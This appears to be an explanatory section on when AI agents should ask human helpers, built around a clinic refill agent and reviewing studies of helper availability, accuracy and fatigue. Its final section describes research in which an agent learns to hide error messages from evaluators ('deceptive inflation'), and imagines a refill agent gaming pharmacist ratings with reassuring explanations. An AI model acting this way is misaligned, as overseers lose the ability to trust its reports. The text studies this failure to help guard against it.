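Agents make many errors even when they have the facts they need. At the clinic where at-risk patients' records list a kidney drug that the agent overlooks, a policy update could permanently remove these errors. If the labels and training cost 5,000, the update would pay for itself after about 21,000 requests compared with routing. Patients would also get their answers at once, and a pharmacist wouldn't have to keep pointing out a drug that is already in the record.

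The case for updating the policy gets stronger as volume grows, because the work of an update hardly changes. The monitor above sends 64 of every 1,000 requests to the pharmacist. At a million requests a month and five minutes each, that is more than 5,300 hours of work a month, or about 33 full-time pharmacists. Helpers can also be asleep, expensive or too slow, and a robot losing its grip on a glass can't wait for an answer.

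Asking and updating can also work together, because the helper's answers can become training data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to collect this data and partly so that people keep the skills they need to oversee the agent. When an agent lacks training, each answer settles the current case and gives the agent an example to learn from, so it can eventually stop asking.

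Not all of this applies when the ambiguity is real. An agent that approves every ambiguous request still gains 11 by learning to hold them, so it should get that update anyway. After that, high volume and scarce helpers still count against asking, but they no longer count in favour of updating. High volume is instead a reason to add the missing fact. If the fee rises above 2.55, the agent should abstain, or, if it can't abstain, hold once the fee passes 7.55.

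The pharmacist's answers can't settle the next patient's case, but they help the developers track the share of at-risk patients and train a better monitor.

### Whether anyone answers

The arithmetic assumes the pharmacist always replies. Early work on robots that ask for help assumed an "oracle", a person who is always available and always right. The robot asked whenever the drawbacks of asking were smaller than those of acting under uncertainty, which is the rule above with the person's error rate set to zero.

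Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with the people in an office building. In their POMDP, each person is a source of observations with a location, a penalty for asking, a probability of answering and a probability that the answer is right. The person tells the robot where it is, but the robot decides where to go, so it is gathering information rather than deferring. Asking the same person again doesn't produce a new observation, whereas reading a noisy sensor again might. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action available without help.

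Researchers surveyed people in 78 offices on how often they were available, and used the results to plan a robot's trip to a laboratory. The best plan was longer than the shortest route because it passed more people who were likely to be in.

A robot can also learn these probabilities as it works, but it performs worse while learning. In a simulation with two helpers who were available 70% and 40% of the time, the robot's estimates reached 67% and 41%. Its average reward was 3.0 per run while learning, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the probabilities from the start. When the robot was lost, it could also attribute a missing answer to the wrong helper, because it didn't know whose door it was at.

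Rosenthal and colleagues charge nothing for a request that nobody answers. For a waiting patient, the delay could be most of the fee. Suppose the fee of 2 applies whether or not the pharmacist replies, and the agent holds the refill if no reply comes. With a probability α of a reply, asking costs

2 + 1.45α + 9(1 − α)

This is below 9 only if α is above about 26%. If the agent abstains when nobody replies, asking beats abstaining immediately only if α is above about 78%.

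Strangers can fall well short of that. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 people do timed jobs in a virtual office while a robot asked them for directions. Of 1,260 requests, 29.3% led to correct help, 21.3% to a refusal and 45.3% to no response at all. Busy people helped less, and even less when the robot asked often. When people had free time, how often it asked made no significant difference. A pharmacist whose job includes answering would surely do better than people playing an online game, but a busy one might also help less when asked often.

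An agent therefore needs a plan for when nobody answers. The *CHAP* proposal lets an agent attach a default to its question, which applies if nobody replies within a set time. The refill agent's default should be to hold or abstain, because a default of approving would bring back the penalty of 20 whenever the pharmacist didn't reply in time.

### Whether the answer is right

The error rate in the cost rule has to be the helper's error rate on the cases the monitor sends. In Shaikh's model of handing problems to a larger language model, the helper has the same accuracy on every case. This simplifies the mathematics but can be very inaccurate when the helper is a person.

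*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the task of deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contain an animal. A model defers about 1% of the images to people, which would cut human review from about 109,000 images a month to about 1,000. Individual volunteers are right about 96% of the time on images in general. When 198 paid participants judged a sample of the deferred images with no information about the model, they were right 58.4% of the time.

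The gap isn't a clean measurement, because the two groups were different people and the researchers chose the sample so that the model was right on exactly half of it. It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on a helper's general accuracy. If the pharmacist erred on 40% of the ambiguous requests, the loss from asking would be 13.6, and the agent would do better to hold them all.

People's accuracy also depended on what they were told about the model. Telling them only that it had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder on images they knew were difficult. Showing them the model's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over both kinds of message about deferral. On images the model got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Bondi and colleagues don't expect these exact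 effects to carry over to other tasks, and two experts who took the same test showed a slightly different pattern.

People and the model also tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing the model's guess, people were right on 66.3% of the images it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. That isn't surprising, since both saw the same pixels. The covariance test described earlier can check whether a pharmacist's answers contain information that the agent's record lacks.

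*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, treats whom to ask and how to ask as open problems. One option it mentions is getting the person's own judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. The refill agent could do this by sending the record without the remark that the patient is probably stable.

An inaccurate helper may still be useful to an agent that learns how far to trust its answers. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) tested this in a simulated chase in which a suggester recommends moves. With a poor suggester, an agent that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, worse than the −10.7 it would have scored without any. An agent that treated the suggester's reliability as another hidden state, and updated its belief with Bayes' rule, scored −8.0. Its own observations during the chase helped it judge the suggestions. The refill agent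 makes one decision per patient and may never see the outcome, so its developers would have to measure the pharmacist's reliability separately.

### What repeated requests do to the helper

A helper's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If the pharmacist's error rate on stable patients rose by the same 11 points, from 5% to 16%, the expected loss from asking would be 4.44, and abstaining would become the better choice. If errors on at-risk patients rose as much, the expected loss from asking would be 6.64.

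Mou and colleagues propose a deferral rule that uses the helper's recent record and sends fewer cases when accuracy drops. With simulated helpers, it did better than a rule that ignored time. However, the system learns about the helper's accuracy only from the cases it sends, and only if someone later checks the answers.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes that a simulated helper becomes more accurate while warming up, then less accurate as cases accumulate. Under that assumption, a needless request costs more than its fee. If the 19 needless requests in the monitor example raised the pharmacist's error rate from 5% to 6%, the extra errors on the 45 ambiguous requests would cost 13 in total.

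Clinical evidence only partly supports the workload explanation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million automatic reminders to 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over time. The study compared clinicians with one another and measured acceptance rather than accuracy, so it didn't separate mistakes from cases where clinicians were right to ignore a useless reminder.

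Ignoring alerts can become a habit, though. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and that clinicians who dismiss false alerts automatically may miss a true one. Timing also contributes to this habit. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

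For the refill agent, the danger is a pharmacist who approves requests without looking. Each such approval costs 20 plus the fee. If the pharmacist does this with a share z of the ambiguous requests, asking costs

3.45 + 18.55z

Abstaining is better than asking once z passes 3%, and holding is better than asking once z passes 30%. A very conscientious pharmacist might stay under 3%, but a little carelessness could make abstaining the better choice. Asking can still be better than holding even when the pharmacist is quite careless.

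The form of the request may affect whether a problem gets stopped. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's software intercepted 97% of the problem prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The mandatory alerts covered more serious problems, so the type of alert doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the figures are a reason to prefer a monitor that holds the refill until someone decides over one that approves it and attaches a note.

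*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes limiting each reviewer's load and testing reviewers with planted errors. About 20 planted requests would usually be enough to distinguish a pharmacist with an error rate of 5% from one with an error rate of 24%, the rate at which asking the pharmacist breaks even with holding. Distinguishing 5% from 6.9%, the rate at which asking breaks even with abstaining, would take at least 500.

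Asking for help can also have benefits beyond getting an answer. In an experiment reported in *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that picked objects from shelves. Most were more likely to interrupt the robot when they trusted it less, and the fitted model suggests that asking for help with difficult objects could raise their trust. A monitor that asks about the right cases may therefore prevent some unnecessary interventions.

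### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Policy updates often depend on people too, because people supply the feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of an agent's attempts, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the agent sees the full situation but the evaluator sees only part of it. This reverses the refill agent's problem, since the evaluator now has the ambiguous observation.

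In one of their examples, an agent that can hide error messages installs software, and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −10, and not trying 0. An attempt that leaves errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and one that hides them is worth −2.

After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure 10% of the time will value that log at −1, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.5 on average. Training on such judgements teaches the agent to hide its errors. Trying without hiding errors would look better only to an evaluator who suspected a hidden failure more than half the time.

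Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores better by making evaluators overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to make sure its work gets noticed, for instance by filling the log with details nobody wants. They proved that if the observations involve no randomness, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

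Training can account for what the evaluator can't see. With simulated evaluators, this led to the best policy in three of four test settings where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent was suppressing error messages, so we can't learn from the comparisons how differently the evaluator would value the two cases. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, just as more labels don't help the refill agent.

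If the developers retrained the refill agent on pharmacists' ratings of its written explanations, the agent could earn better ratings by writing "No kidney disease on record" for every ambiguous request, while its decisions stayed the same or got worse. The statement would be true each time and might reassure a pharmacist who saw nothing else. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing evaluations that take little effort with some more laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything, or letting evaluators question the agent. Questioning wouldn't help here, because the refill agent doesn't have the answer either. The pharmacists would need to phone the clinic before rating a decision, as they do before making one.
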